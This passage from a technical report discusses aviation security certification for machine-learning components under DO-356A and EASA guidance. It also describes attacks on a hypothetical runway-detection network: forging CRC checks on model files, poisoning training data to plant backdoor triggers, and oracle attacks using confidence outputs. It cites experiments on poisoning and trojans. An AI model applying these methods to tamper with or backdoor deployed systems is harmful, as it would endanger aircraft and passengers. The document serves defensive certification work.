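It has also argued for years about what a SAL can apply to. According to meeting notes from RTCA (2017), Thales objected that the SAL 2 objectives seemed to cover only security functions, when a company might instead want to strengthen the interfaces of its existing software. By 2025 the dispute had moved to equipment on the ground. EASA proposed more flexibility, including recognising some non-technical measures at SAL 1. One participant asked how ground equipment that nobody certifies could hold SAL 2, and Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace objected that SALs address only technical solutions. Another member sensibly suggested accepting physical and operational controls wherever the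 applicant has evidence that they work. The dispute matters for the runway finder because the computers used to train its network are on the ground. Its maker could restrict who may change the training data, but might not be able to claim a SAL for doing so.

### What the system and software teams exchange

Under ARP4754A and DO-178C, the system team gives the software team a description of the system, the DAL and the requirements the software must meet. Security requirements follow the same route. If the risk assessment requires a signature check on model files, the check becomes a system requirement, and the system team allocates it to the loading software. The software team then turns it into detailed requirements and code, as it would any other requirement. The software team also needs the SAL, which determines how many of DO-356A's objectives apply.

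Information comes back up as derived requirements, which the software team adds for its own reasons and which do not follow directly from anything the system team asked for. Suppose the system team expected the runway finder's network to be part of the main program, but the programmers keep it in a separate file so that they can update it more easily. They now need a function that loads the file, which creates an interface that the security engineers did not know about when they wrote their scenarios. The security engineers have to assess this interface and may require a signature check. The check needs a cryptographic key, so the programmers add requirements for storing and replacing the key, and those have to go up for review too. A debugging connector left on the circuit board would need the same review, even if the programmers thought of it only as a convenience.

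Blecken and colleagues found that ARP4754A and DO-178C define how ordinary development information passes between system and software teams, but that no comparable description exists for security information. They propose that the system team should always pass on security requirements and SALs, and that it *may* also pass on the threat scenarios. Making the scenarios optional seems too weak. As they explain, testers derive attack tests from the scenarios, so a software team without them would have to guess what to attack.

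Companies that sell equipment for many types of aircraft can get it approved on its own, under a European technical standard order, before anyone installs it. AMC 20-42 allows an aircraft manufacturer to take credit for the security measures in such equipment and for their SALs. But EASA acknowledged at the December 2025 meeting that this credit is difficult to obtain in practice, because many of the objectives apply to the whole aircraft. The runway finder's supplier could therefore do thorough security work and still have to repeat part of it for each customer.

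### Which evidence carries over

*Security development* objectives in DO-356A are those a software team may be able to meet by extending its existing work. *Security-specific* objectives have no counterpart in DO-178C. They include identifying vulnerabilities and *refutation*, which means trying to disprove the claim that a product is secure. The table shows how this distinction applies to the main kinds of evidence.

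| Evidence | What it contributes to security | What the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A precise statement of what each security measure must do | Assumptions, interfaces, and ways to bypass or tamper with the measure |
| Trace links | The code and tests that belong to each measure | Labels that mark security requirements |
| Design and code reviews | Detection of mistakes in the measure | A security architecture and a security coding standard |
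| Requirements-based tests | Proof that the measure works as specified | Abnormal inputs that an attacker might choose |
| Structural coverage | Discovery of code that no requirement explains, such as a forgotten test command | Tests of long sequences and of data left over from earlier runs |
| Configuration records | A list of builds that contain a vulnerable component | Protection of the records and files against deliberate changes |
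| Vulnerability analysis | No DO-178C counterpart | The whole analysis |
| Refutation | No DO-178C counterpart | The whole activity, from an attacker's point of view |

Blecken and colleagues consider the changes to requirements and design work minor, but caution that a team that satisfies DO-178C may still need additional evidence for the matching security objective. For example, a reviewer may confirm that a signature check meets its requirement without asking whether somebody could skip the check by restarting the computer halfway through.

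This evidence is more useful for the conventional software in the runway finder than for the network, because trace links and code coverage reveal little about it.

Vulnerability analysis starts from a list of weaknesses in the product and assesses how each could affect safety. The list must cover purchased components, which would include a network the company obtained already trained. At the December 2025 meeting, EASA called guidance on off-the-shelf components critical because applicants handle them so differently, with some relying on a component's service history and others on a Common Criteria evaluation. Service history is poor evidence of security because years without an incident may only mean that nobody has attacked the component.

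Existing problem reports are a useful starting point for the list. A software team can obtain approval with some known defects still open if it shows that they are acceptable for safety. Butcher (2021), in *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, cites the standard's warning that people may know of a defect for years before anyone realises it is a vulnerability. He recommends finding as many defects as possible before deciding which of them an attacker could exploit. The argument that a defect is harmless should be as strong as the argument that it is dangerous. For example, a calculation may overflow only if it receives a value that an earlier filter always removes. If a later change to the filter let that value through, the defect would become a vulnerability without any change to the calculation.

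### Refutation testing

Verification and refutation can test the same signature check in different ways. To verify it, a tester presents files with valid and invalid signatures and confirms that the software accepts only the valid ones. To refute it, a tester might try cases that no requirement mentions, such as sending a file whose header declares an impossible length, cutting the power during loading, or swapping the file after the software has checked it but before the software uses it. DO-356A recommends keeping the two activities separate because verification starts from requirements and refutation starts from what an attacker would try.

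The standard lists five kinds of refutation activity:

- penetration testing, in which testers try to break in;
- fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs and watches for abnormal behaviour;
- static analysis, which searches the source code for dangerous constructions;
- dynamic analysis, which monitors the program while it runs;
- formal proof, which establishes mathematically that certain errors cannot occur.

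Some of these will be familiar to a DO-178C team, perhaps under other names. Butcher advises combining several, since each misses some problems. Fuzzing may miss a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, because a C program can keep running after one occurs. Ada can detect the error at run time, but if a team turns this checking on for tests and leaves it out of the final program, the program it tested differs slightly from the one that will fly.

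DO-356A has three objectives for refutation. The applicant must analyse the product for new vulnerabilities, test how exposed they are, and keep a test plan whose results it can account for. The applicant records the vulnerabilities in a dossier and can then fix each one, protect it with a security measure, rely on a defence elsewhere in the aircraft, or argue that the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

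The standard does not specify how much of this is enough. Butcher wrote the guidance for HICLASS, a British aerospace research programme, after another of its reports identified this gap. He suggests that test plans should state what each activity can and cannot find, and should match the strength of the evidence to the SAL. This makes a plan easier to review but does not establish when to stop testing. For example, a team that fuzzes an interface for a week without a crash cannot tell what a second week would find.

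### Why correct software may not resist attack

The checksum in the contractor scenario shows how software can meet all its requirements and still let an attacker in. Many loading systems use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short number calculated from the contents of a file. If the file changes in transit, the number will almost certainly no longer match. With a 32-bit CRC, random damage has about one chance in 2³², or 4.3 billion, of going unnoticed. A programmer can implement the check without error, and a tester can confirm that it catches every damaged file in the test set.

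An attacker can choose changes to a model file that leave its CRC the same. The CRC calculation is linear, so after altering the file the attacker can solve a small set of equations to find a few dozen other bits to flip that will restore the original number. A neural network has plenty of suitable bits, because changing the last binary digit of a few dozen weights has almost no effect on the output. The adjustment therefore does not interfere with the behaviour the attacker wants. The loader still meets its requirement when it accepts the altered file.

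A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file produce the same value. It does not help if the attacker can also replace the stored hash. A digital signature protects against that too, as long as the supplier's private key stays secret. Members of the joint committee discussed the choice between a CRC and SHA-256 in spring 2025 and noted that it depends on how much protection the software needs. One warned against assuming that a closed system is secure merely because it can detect corrupted files.

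High structural coverage can be just as misleading. Butcher describes tests that find no faults despite achieving 100% modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest kind that DO-178C requires, in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. When the testers run the same tests again without resetting the program in between, coverage is still 100%, but data left over from earlier tests leads to a buffer overflow. Coverage showed which code the tests reached, but not all the states in which the code could run. ForAllSecure's *Leveraging Fuzz Testing to Achieve ED-203A / DO-356A* reports that, under the standard, traditional functional verification is considered insufficient for finding hidden vulnerabilities in an implementation. ForAllSecure sells fuzzing software, so it has an interest in this claim, but Butcher's example supports the claim.

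Defenders of DO-178C can reply that following it removes many defects before an attacker could use them. Teams that follow it look for unexplained code, test abnormal inputs and review what they write. ForAllSecure also cites the standard's observation that most published vulnerabilities are in software, where careful development should help. Torens cites earlier work which found that engineers generally build and test safety-critical systems to much higher standards than even important business systems. A team that also proves its code free of run-time errors can rule out buffer overflows.

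This is a good reason to expect fewer coding mistakes in avionics than in ordinary software, although Torens gives no figures. It does not help when the requirement itself is flawed, as with the CRC. It also does little for a neural network, whose weights may be harmful even when all the surrounding code is correct.

### Frictions in practice

Patching a vulnerability in certified aircraft software takes longer than patching an office program, for which a company may publish a correction within days. The aircraft supplier has to work out which requirements, code and tests the patch affects, repeat the relevant verification and obtain approval. Skipping the verification would put security as well as safety at risk, because a hurried change can make an old defect exploitable. The supplier may therefore ask airlines to disconnect an interface or restrict access while it prepares the patch. LDRA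 says that adding security to software after certification is either costly or ineffective.

The supplier can normally reuse evidence for parts of the software that a change does not affect. Switzerland's aviation office, in comments published by EASA, argued that this does not hold for security because systems are interconnected, and that an assessment may have to include equipment already installed. Retraining causes a similar problem within the runway finder, since it can change every weight in the network and invalidate most of the old test evidence. A designer can reduce the problem by putting security measures in the conventional software around the network, where engineers can correct them without retraining the network.

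Committee members also disagree about deadlines for dealing with vulnerabilities. A group revising the guidance on security events planned to suggest timelines, but Willm worried that authorities would turn the suggestions into requirements. Schwindt replied that if the industry did not define reasonable times, the courts eventually would, and probably not in the industry's favour.

Suppliers often put optional functions in every copy of a program and disable those that a customer has not bought. DO-178C permits this deactivated code if the team shows that it cannot run by accident, but an attacker who can change the configuration setting that disables it may still run it. If the runway finder included a disabled function for recording raw camera images, the security engineers would have to treat that setting as an asset to protect, or ask the programmers to remove the function from aircraft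 that do not use it.

*User-modifiable software.* DO-178C lets airlines change certain parts of a program without further approval, provided the changes stay within limits agreed at certification. The supplier must protect the rest of the program from these changes and show that the tool it provides is the only means of making them. A well-designed menu may be enough if only honest airline employees are considered, but the claim is much stronger if it must also hold against an attacker, and it then calls for authentication and refutation testing.

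*Parameter data items* are separate data files that affect how a program behaves without changing its code. DO-178C allows a team to verify the program and the file separately under certain conditions. One is that the program can handle any file with the permitted structure and values. But a permitted value can still be wrong. Suppose the runway finder reads the camera's mounting angle from such a file, and an attacker changes it by half a degree, which is within the permitted range. At a distance of three kilometres, the estimated runway position moves about 26 metres sideways. A range check cannot detect this change, but a signature check can, if the supplier signed the correct file. In the spring 2025 discussion of secure distribution, Ted Patmore of Delta said that signatures and certificates work equally well for software and data. The supplier therefore has no technical reason to protect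 the model file less well than the program.

*Field-loadable software.* Signatures offer limited protection if the equipment that handles the files is insecure. Airlines said at the December 2025 meeting that they struggle to secure their ground support equipment because of weak access control and old products with vulnerabilities that nobody will fix. Members of the joint committee also disagree about how much detail to prescribe for the loading process. Schwindt preferred to specify the required cryptographic strength and leave the signing method open, so suppliers could adopt newer methods. That seems right for aircraft with long service lives, but an authority would then have to judge each supplier's choice.

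*Development tools.* The companion standard DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool, which means gathering evidence that a team can rely on its output without checking it by hand. DO-356A lets teams qualify tools that could miss a vulnerability, such as static analysers, at the least demanding of DO-330's five levels. Tools that only carry out attacks during refutation testing need no security qualification, because a failure only means one less successful attack. Butcher nevertheless wants applicants to document the limitations of both kinds of tool. Qualification gives little assurance against later tampering with a tool. The tools that train and convert the runway finder's network deserve particular care, since a reviewer could not detect the effects of such tampering by reading the weights.

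When DO-178C requires independent verification, a colleague on the developer's team can do it, but that colleague may share the developer's assumptions about how people will use the product. Refutation testers need to be free of those assumptions. Butcher suggests automatically generated tests as one remedy, because fuzzing can produce inputs that the designers thought impossible. Someone still has to choose which interfaces to fuzz, and a tester who believes the camera link is safe may never select it.

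## What EASA's concept papers ask for, 2020 to 2024

A company that wants to fly a neural network can start with the existing software standard. Dmitriev and colleagues argued that this standard may be enough at Level D. At Level C the company also needs traces from code to low-level requirements, and tests that exercise every statement. The traces cannot explain the runway finder's weights, and a test with one image could exercise every statement without showing whether the network can find a runway.

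EASA began work on an alternative in October 2018, when it set up an internal task force on AI, and published its first roadmap in February 2020. It published *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01) in December 2021, a draft of Issue 02 for comment in February 2023, and the final Issue 02 in March 2024. Issue 01 covers only Level 1 AI, which assists a person who takes every decision and action. Issue 02 adds Level 2, where the system may select and carry out actions under a person's oversight. For example, a runway finder that draws the runway on a display would be Level 1, and one that steers the aircraft while the pilot supervises would be Level 2.

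Neither paper is a rule, and EASA warns that following the guidance does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the guidance to a project through a certification review item, a document that sets out its position on one applicant's design. According to the foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The runway finder's maker may therefore have to meet these objectives before a general rule exists, just as the makers of connected airliners had to meet security objectives before there was a general rule on security.

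### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Much of the reasoning in the concept papers comes from EASA's joint work with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a camera-based landing aid similar to the runway finder. The partners published reports in 2020 and 2021, and EASA relies on the first for three questions: how well anyone can predict a network's performance on new images, how to check that a data set matches the intended conditions, and how much a trained network changes when its training data change slightly.

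EASA defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the AI/ML constituent meets its requirements, handles new data and is robust. Like development assurance, it addresses errors. Deliberately mislabelling training images is not an error in this sense, although some of the same checks might catch the result.

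EASA made its definition of learning assurance more cautious between the two issues. In 2021 it defined learning assurance as providing generalisation and robustness "guarantees", but by 2024 it had replaced "guarantees" with "capabilities".

Learning assurance turns the V of conventional development into a W, because engineers in effect build the network twice, once by training it and once by converting it for the airborne computer, and have to verify it each time. For the runway finder, the steps are:

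1. *Requirements.* The engineers define the ODD, the requirements for safety and security, and the quality that the data must have.
2. *Data management.* They collect, label and clean the images, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. *Learning management and training.* They choose the kind of network, the loss and the acceptable levels of performance and robustness. They then train the network and use the validation set to compare versions.
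4. *Learning process verification.* They measure the trained network's performance on the test set, and check its stability and robustness.
5. *Implementation.* They freeze the weights, convert the network and build it into software or hardware. The result is the *inference model*, the version that flies.
6. *Inference model verification.* They repeat many of the tests on the converted network and confirm that conversion has not harmed it.
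7. *Final checks.* They confirm that the data covered the whole ODD, that the verification was complete, and that the constituent meets its requirements.

The ordinary software around the network goes through its own V-cycle in parallel. DO-178C is also relevant to the implementation step, where EASA expects its existing software guidance to cover most of what the team needs for the code that runs the network. The agency expects graphics processors to need new guidance because their timing can be hard to predict.

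### What statistical evidence can show

In a DO-178C project, engineers argue from requirements, traces and coverage. In a learning assurance project, much of the argument is statistical. Let E_in be the network's average error on the training data, and E_out the error to expect in operation. The difference between them is the generalisation gap, G = |E_out − E_in|. Objective LM-04 asks the applicant for a bound on this gap, in the form

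P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. One classical result, which EASA reproduces, gives

G < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the chosen kind of network can represent. If d is one million, keeping the gap below 0.1 takes about 730 million labelled images. EASA concedes, citing the 2020 report, that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It therefore allows applicants to derive a bound from a large separate test set instead.

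Even a tight bound would offer little protection against an attacker. The probability applies to data drawn at random from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and EASA notes that the errors are averages, but an attacker chooses images deliberately. A network might fail on one random image in a million and still fail on every image that contains a certain mark, if that mark never appears by chance. The security objectives have to cover these deliberately chosen inputs because the bound does not.

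### Security in Issue 01

Issue 01 contained less than two pages on security. EASA kept the existing framework, in which the applicant follows AMC 20-42 and carries out a PISRA, and added two objectives. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies security risks that affect safety, including those from the use of machine learning. Under IS-02, the applicant documents how it will mitigate them.

The guidance named two kinds of attack to consider: unauthorised modification of training, validation or test data, and the "adversarial attack", an input that looks genuine to a person but makes the network give a wrong output. Applicants were also to tell EASA as soon as practical which scenarios they would consider.

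Issue 01 had no separate objective for showing that the mitigations worked. Its introductory text called for checking their effectiveness through analysis, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing, but an applicant who followed only the numbered objectives could have stopped after writing a plan.

### The three objectives in Issue 02

The security objectives in section C.2.3 of Issue 02 correspond to the main steps of the existing process: finding the risks, reducing them and checking the result.

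*IS-01* asks the applicant to identify security risks with an effect on safety "for each AI-based (sub)system and its data sets", and to identify and address the threats that machine learning introduces. Because the objective covers data sets, the applicant has to assess the training images even if they lie outside the security perimeter it has drawn around the aircraft.

In its anticipated means of compliance, EASA suggests that applicants consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. It also refers them to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a December 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for a table of possible threats. Here EASA writes that the applicant "could" address the listed attacks, which is weaker than the "should" in Issue 01.

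An applicant who relied only on EASA's short list would miss some threats. The list omits model tampering, although the objective is broad enough to include it. Its description of evasion refers to "small perturbations", which fits a few altered pixels better than a large pattern painted beside a runway. Issue 01 describes an input that looks genuine to a person, which would not clearly cover the painted pattern either.

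In *IS-02*, EASA asks applicants to document their approach to mitigating the risks they have found. It expects controls specific to machine learning in addition to ordinary ones such as access restrictions and signatures. It refers applicants to the machine learning part of ENISA's table of controls instead of listing the specific controls itself. EASA adds that some of these controls "appear to be in line with" learning assurance objectives, but does not say which.

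The new objective *IS-03* requires the applicant to validate and verify that the controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level. EASA expects the applicant to do this during the normal verification steps and gives two examples. For poisoning, the applicant could use STRIP before the model enters service. This technique blends inputs with other images to look for hidden triggers. For evasion, EASA points to the adversarial test cases in learning assurance objective LM-13.

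The main changes between the two issues were:

| | Issue 01 (2021) | Issue 02 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Security objectives | IS-01 and IS-02 | IS-01, IS-02 and IS-03 |
| Attacks named | Poisoning and adversarial inputs | Evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks; denial of service in the guidance for organisations |
| Catalogue of threats and controls | None | ENISA's 2021 report |
| Early list of scenarios for EASA | Expected | Not mentioned |
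| Adversarial test cases | For the trained model and the inference model | For the trained model |
| Adjustment by SAL | None | Yes |
| Duties of the organisation | A way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | The same, plus continuous assessment of security risks |

The February 2023 draft already contained most of this, including IS-03 and the references to ENISA, but it listed only evasion and oracle attacks under IS-01. EASA added poisoning and the STRIP example in the final version. This was a sensible correction, since poisoning is the attack that most clearly sets a learned component apart from ordinary software.

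### How security depends on learning assurance

IS-02 and IS-03 contain few technical instructions, so an applicant will have to meet them largely through other objectives. EASA does not provide a full mapping between them. The table shows how the main attacks relate to the objectives in Issue 02. The objective codes stand for development assurance (DA), data management (DM), learning management (LM), implementation (IMP), configuration management (CM) and organisations (ORG).

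| Attack | Relevant objectives | What they contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | DA-04, DM-07, CM-01, ORG-02 | Records of where data came from; protection in storage and transit; control of versions | Data that was already malicious when the company received it |
| Model tampering | IMP-06, CM-01 | A check that conversion preserved the network's properties; a record of the approved version | Changes that ordinary test images do not reveal |
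| Evasion | LM-12, LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10 | Tests with noise, bad weather and, for the trained model, adversarial inputs | How strong the attacks should be; repeat attacks after conversion |
| Oracle attack | None directly | Little | Access to the equipment and to its detailed outputs |
| Denial of service | IMP-01, ORG-02 | Limits on computing time; assessment of malformed or unusually slow inputs | How to search for the slowest inputs |

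Under DA-04, the applicant sets requirements for where data comes from, how it is traced and how it is protected against corruption. DM-07 calls for checking the data against these requirements, and CM-01 for keeping every data set and processing tool under configuration control. If the applicant later discovers a malicious batch of images, the resulting records should let it identify which networks were trained on that batch.

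When data come from outside, such as an open collection on the internet, EASA allows the applicant to trace them back only to a stage after the original source, if the applicant explains how the source has been managed up to that point. Even a complete record that starts at download would not show whether someone had altered the images earlier.

The statistical checks under DM-07 could also miss an attack. They compare the distribution of quantities such as altitude, time of day and brightness with what the ODD requires. If someone altered the labels on 200 of 100,000 runway images, none of those distributions would change. A review of the labels has a better chance of catching the change, and EASA calls for special attention to labels, particularly when people label data by hand.

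DA-04 deals mainly with accidental corruption, and EASA refers the reader to ORG-02 for deliberate alteration. ORG-02 applies to the organisation rather than to a particular design, and in it EASA asks the company to assess security risks continuously during design, production and operation. The suggested scenarios include altered data sets and *sponge examples*, which are inputs designed to make a network take as long as possible to compute its output. EASA wrote ORG-02 to prepare companies for the Part-IS regulations on information security, the first of which became applicable on 16 October 2025 and the second in 2026. A company could therefore use its Part-IS processes as evidence that it protects its training data, but it would still have to connect them to the risks it identified for the runway finder under IS-01.

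**Robustness.** LM-12 concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise. LM-13 concerns adverse conditions and is the closest learning assurance comes to refutation. It calls for test cases at the edges of the ODD, such as snow or fog, cases outside the ODD, and adversarial cases, which do not come from the requirements but might still disrupt the network.

EASA suggests that engineers could use formal methods to find adversarial cases. An optimisation program would search for an input that makes the network fail, as an attacker would. The engineers could then add the inputs it finds to the training data and retrain the network. EASA cautions that current formal methods can examine only the neighbourhood of particular inputs, not the whole operational design domain (ODD). If the team changes the network because of a weakness that verification revealed, the test set may no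 longer be independent, and the team may have to collect a new one.

In Issue 01, EASA asked for adversarial test cases both before and after conversion to the inference model. In Issue 02, EASA kept them in LM-13 but dropped them from IMP-10, the corresponding objective for the inference model. The network installed in the aircraft may have less precise weights than the one tested before conversion, so an adversarial input that fails against one may succeed against the other. Under IMP-06, the applicant has to confirm that conversion has not harmed the network's properties. That could cover this risk, but only if the applicant lists resistance to adversarial inputs among those properties. It would be safer to put the adversarial cases back into IMP-10.

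**Purchased models.** The objectives are weakest for a network bought ready to run. EASA does not apply LM-13 to such a network, asks the buyer to prepare only a test data set, and accepts the seller's documentation for much of the evidence about training. The impact assessment for reused models covers their intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance, documentation, licence and required development level, but does not mention security. A buyer who followed only these objectives could install a network without testing it against attacks or learning where its training data came from. IS-01 to IS-03 still apply, but without the learning assurance evidence that would normally support them.

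Some objectives can conflict. Under EXP-04, an explainability objective, the system should be able to indicate how confident the network is in its output. This helps a pilot decide whether to trust the runway position, but it also helps someone carrying out an oracle attack on a second-hand unit. The attacker can alter an image slightly, see whether the network's confidence falls, and keep the changes that lower it. The runway finder's maker could show the pilot only a coarse warning and keep the exact value inside the equipment. EASA does not discuss this trade-off.

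### How the demands vary with criticality

EASA divides its guidance into four blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. Security is part of the trustworthiness analysis, which every applicant must complete in full. Learning assurance is part of AI assurance, where the demands can vary more with the application.

An applicant that cannot fully meet the learning assurance or explainability objectives may compensate with safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that switches the network off and hands over to a conventional backup. EASA expressly rules this out for the security objectives. The applicant can still propose the same monitor as a security control under IS-02, but must then show under IS-03 that it works against an attacker.

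In section D.3, EASA adjusts the security objectives by SAL. Depending on the level, the applicant must satisfy an objective with independence, satisfy it without independence, or negotiate it with the authority. IS-01 appears to apply at every SAL, while IS-02 and IS-03 appear to become negotiable at SAL 1. This would fit DO-356A, which associates SAL 1 with minor effects.

The arrangement is harder to apply to data poisoning. The standards committee has not settled whether measures on the ground can have a SAL, so an applicant may not know how much evidence EASA expects for the controls on who may change the training data.

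EASA also limits where applicants may use machine learning. It initially excludes supervised learning from DAL A and B items, and it allows unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, no higher than DAL D. EASA says it set these limits because it has little operational experience with the guidance and because, for some of the harder objectives, it does not yet have a means of compliance suited to the most critical applications. It plans to revisit the limits as it gains experience.

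Designers can normally use independent channels to justify a lower DAL for each channel. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside an AI/ML constituent, so a designer could not lower a network from DAL B to DAL C by adding a second network to the same constituent. For the system as a whole, EASA advised in Issue 01 that the conventional parts should generally receive the higher DAL where the architecture allows different levels. A learned component may therefore still contribute to a critical function if the function relies mostly on conventional equipment.

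The DAL limit protects less against attacks than against failures. Suppose the runway finder is at DAL C because the crew would notice a wrong position by comparing it with a conventional navigation display. An attacker who misleads the network and also alters the navigation database could make both sources show the same wrong position. The consequences could be catastrophic even though the network is at DAL C. Under DO-356A, the security measures against this attack would need SAL 3 and SAL 2. The DAL limit therefore does not mean that a learned component needs only modest protection.

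### Designing for defences that may not last

EASA acknowledges that nobody has yet shown any widely accepted defence to work in every case. It also warns that a learned component's initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. Applicants should therefore design systems to be resilient and to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

The warning that protection may degrade faster than usual is plausible because a learned component's defences may depend on what attackers know. A newly published attack may defeat a network that resisted all earlier ones, and fixing the weakness may require retraining, new tests and a new approval. ORG-02 calls for continuous assessment but, like AMC 20-42, sets no interval at which applicants must retest their networks against newer attacks. A fixed interval would be reasonable if protection does fade faster than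 usual.

The monitoring objectives only partly fill this gap. Under SA-02 and SA-03, the applicant chooses which data to record in service and sets thresholds to show whether its design assumptions still hold. This should detect gradual changes, such as airports installing runway lighting that the training images did not include. It could miss a targeted attack, which might affect a single landing and leave the fleet's average performance unchanged.

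Failing safely is also harder under attack than after an ordinary fault, because the system must first detect that something is wrong. EASA wants the system to be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the expected conditions, its outputs are plausible and the network is sufficiently confident. An adversarial image could pass all three checks. Its brightness and contrast may be normal, it may shift the estimated runway position by only thirty metres, and the network's confidence may be high. Comparison with an independent source, such as a radio landing system, is more promising because the attacker would have to spoof that source too.

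EASA does not explain what failing *securely* means. For the runway finder, it could reasonably mean that an attacker should gain nothing by causing a failure. If the monitor switches the network off whenever the two sources disagree by more than ten metres, an attacker could trigger a disagreement just before touchdown, when the crew has least time to react. The designer would have to show that the crew can still land or go around from that point. The fallback should also not weaken other defences, for example by loading an older network file without checking its signature.

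### Named threats, but no pass mark

Issue 02 identifies attacks for applicants to consider but does not set a required level of resistance. For LM-13, EASA does not specify a perturbation size, number of attempts or acceptable success rate for the attacker. Under LM-02, the applicant defines its own measures and acceptable levels of robustness and stability, which EASA says generally depend on the use case. For stability, the perturbations should be representative of the ODD. This is useful guidance for sensor noise, but an attacker can also use disturbances that do not occur naturally.

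Two suppliers can both perform and document adversarial tests, as LM-13 asks, and the one with less demanding tests can have the better-looking report. Suppose they test the same network. The first lets an attack program change each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255, runs it for an hour and finds no failures. The second allows eight steps, runs several programs for a month and finds hundreds of failures.

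EASA requires the remaining security risk to be acceptable under the certification specifications. This is the right principle, because a weakness matters less if nobody could reach the camera link to exploit it. But to apply this principle, the applicant has to turn its test results into a level of threat. Methods such as the one Lomas describes score an attacker's preparation, opportunity and expertise. Neither EASA nor the published accounts of DO-356A explain how a network's resistance to, for example, 10,000 adversarial images should change that score. An attacker who has already copied the network through an oracle attack may need much less preparation, so the score could also depend on how many second-hand units attackers could buy and query.

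The same complaint applies to conventional refutation, because DO-356A does not specify when testers may stop. But in conventional refutation, engineers can at least repair a particular defect and explain why the repair works. After retraining a network against a set of adversarial images, engineers can report that those images no longer succeed, but they may not be able to explain why other adversarial images would fail.

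A fixed numerical limit would have been premature in 2024. The right limit for a program that finds runways would not suit one that suggests radio frequencies, and setting a limit too early might encourage suppliers to train their models just to meet it. EASA also expected to refine LM-13 with results from MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on approving machine-learning applications.

EASA could still have asked applicants to commit to a test plan before testing. For data representativeness, it already advises them to set the requirements for their statistical methods in advance, so that they do not justify a choice after seeing the results. The same advice would suit LM-13. The runway finder's maker would state which attacks it will try, how large a change it will allow, how much computing time it will use and what result would count as a failure. It could send EASA this plan with the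 early list of scenarios that Issue 01 called for, and the agency could object to tests that were too easy before the maker had paid for them.

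## Poisoned training data and altered models

A test plan agreed with EASA in advance stops a supplier from choosing easy tests, but it can only include inputs that somebody thought to try. A *backdoor* is a hidden response to a trigger, which is one particular pattern that the attacker chooses and keeps secret. A network with a backdoor, also called a "trojaned" network, works normally until the trigger appears, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model afterwards.

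### How a network learns a backdoor

Suppose the runway finder has 100,000 training images. An attacker adds a small white cross beside the runway in 1,000 of them and moves the labels of those images 30 metres to the left. Training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss. If the loss is the square of the position error in metres, a network that is usually about 2 metres off has an average loss of about 4. If the network does not respond to the cross, the altered images add 0.01 × 30², or 9, to that average. The training algorithm can remove most of this extra loss by adjusting the weights until the network shifts its answer to the left when a cross is present. This barely raises the loss on the other 99,000 images because none of them contains a cross.

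Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. They put a nine-pixel square in the corner of 600 of 50,000 training images and labelled those 600 as 7. The resulting network classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, slightly more than the 98.62% for a network trained on clean data. When they added the square to new digits, the network classified 99.86% of them as 7.

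### Why a clean test set misses it

Let q be the share of test images that contain the trigger, e_c the network's error rate on images without it, and e_t the error rate on images with it. The test then measures

(1 − q) · e_c + q · e_t

If q is zero, e_t has no effect on the result, even if it is 100%. A larger clean test set gives a more precise estimate of e_c but no information about e_t. If a mark like the attacker's occurs naturally in one image in a billion, a test set of 10,000 images has only about a one in 100,000 chance of containing it.

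A backdoored network can even score higher than a clean one if the engineers pick their test images at random from the same collection as the training images. If the attacker altered the collection before the engineers divided it, a test set of 20,000 images would include about 200 with a cross and a wrong label. The backdoored network's wrong answers would match those labels, so the test would count them as correct. The test would mark a clean network's correct answers on the same images as wrong, lowering its score by about one percentage point. The runway finder's maker should therefore collect at least some test images separately, for example on its own flights, and measure the runway's position without using the supplier's labels.

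Researchers avoid the problem by using two test sets. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an unmodified set to measure ordinary accuracy and a set of images stamped with the trigger to measure the attack's effect. An applicant cannot build the second set without knowing the trigger.

### Experiments on landing pads, road signs and traffic

*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested a task similar to the runway finder's. The researchers filmed landing pads from a small unmanned aircraft, extracted more than 5,000 images and used 60% of them for training. They added a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images, gave those images wrong labels, and adapted a network that somebody else had trained for general image recognition. The network was right on 96.4%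 of images without the pattern and 73.3% of images with it.

This attack would be hard to carry out unnoticed, since few attackers could alter almost a third of a company's training data. It was also unreliable, because the network still gave the right answer for nearly three quarters of the marked pads. Ahmari and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a network trained only on clean images, so the backdoor's effect on normal performance is unknown.

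Object detectors, which locate things in an image as well as naming them, are closer to the runway finder than networks that only classify images. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks meant to make four common detectors miss any road sign that carried a blue square. It compared an attack that alters only the training data with its own attack, which also changes the loss function and so requires control of the training process. It also repeated the test on photographs of real signs with the trigger physically attached. The table gives the share of marked signs that the detectors missed.

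| Detector | Data only, digital trigger | Data only, physical trigger | Data and loss, digital trigger | Data and loss, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
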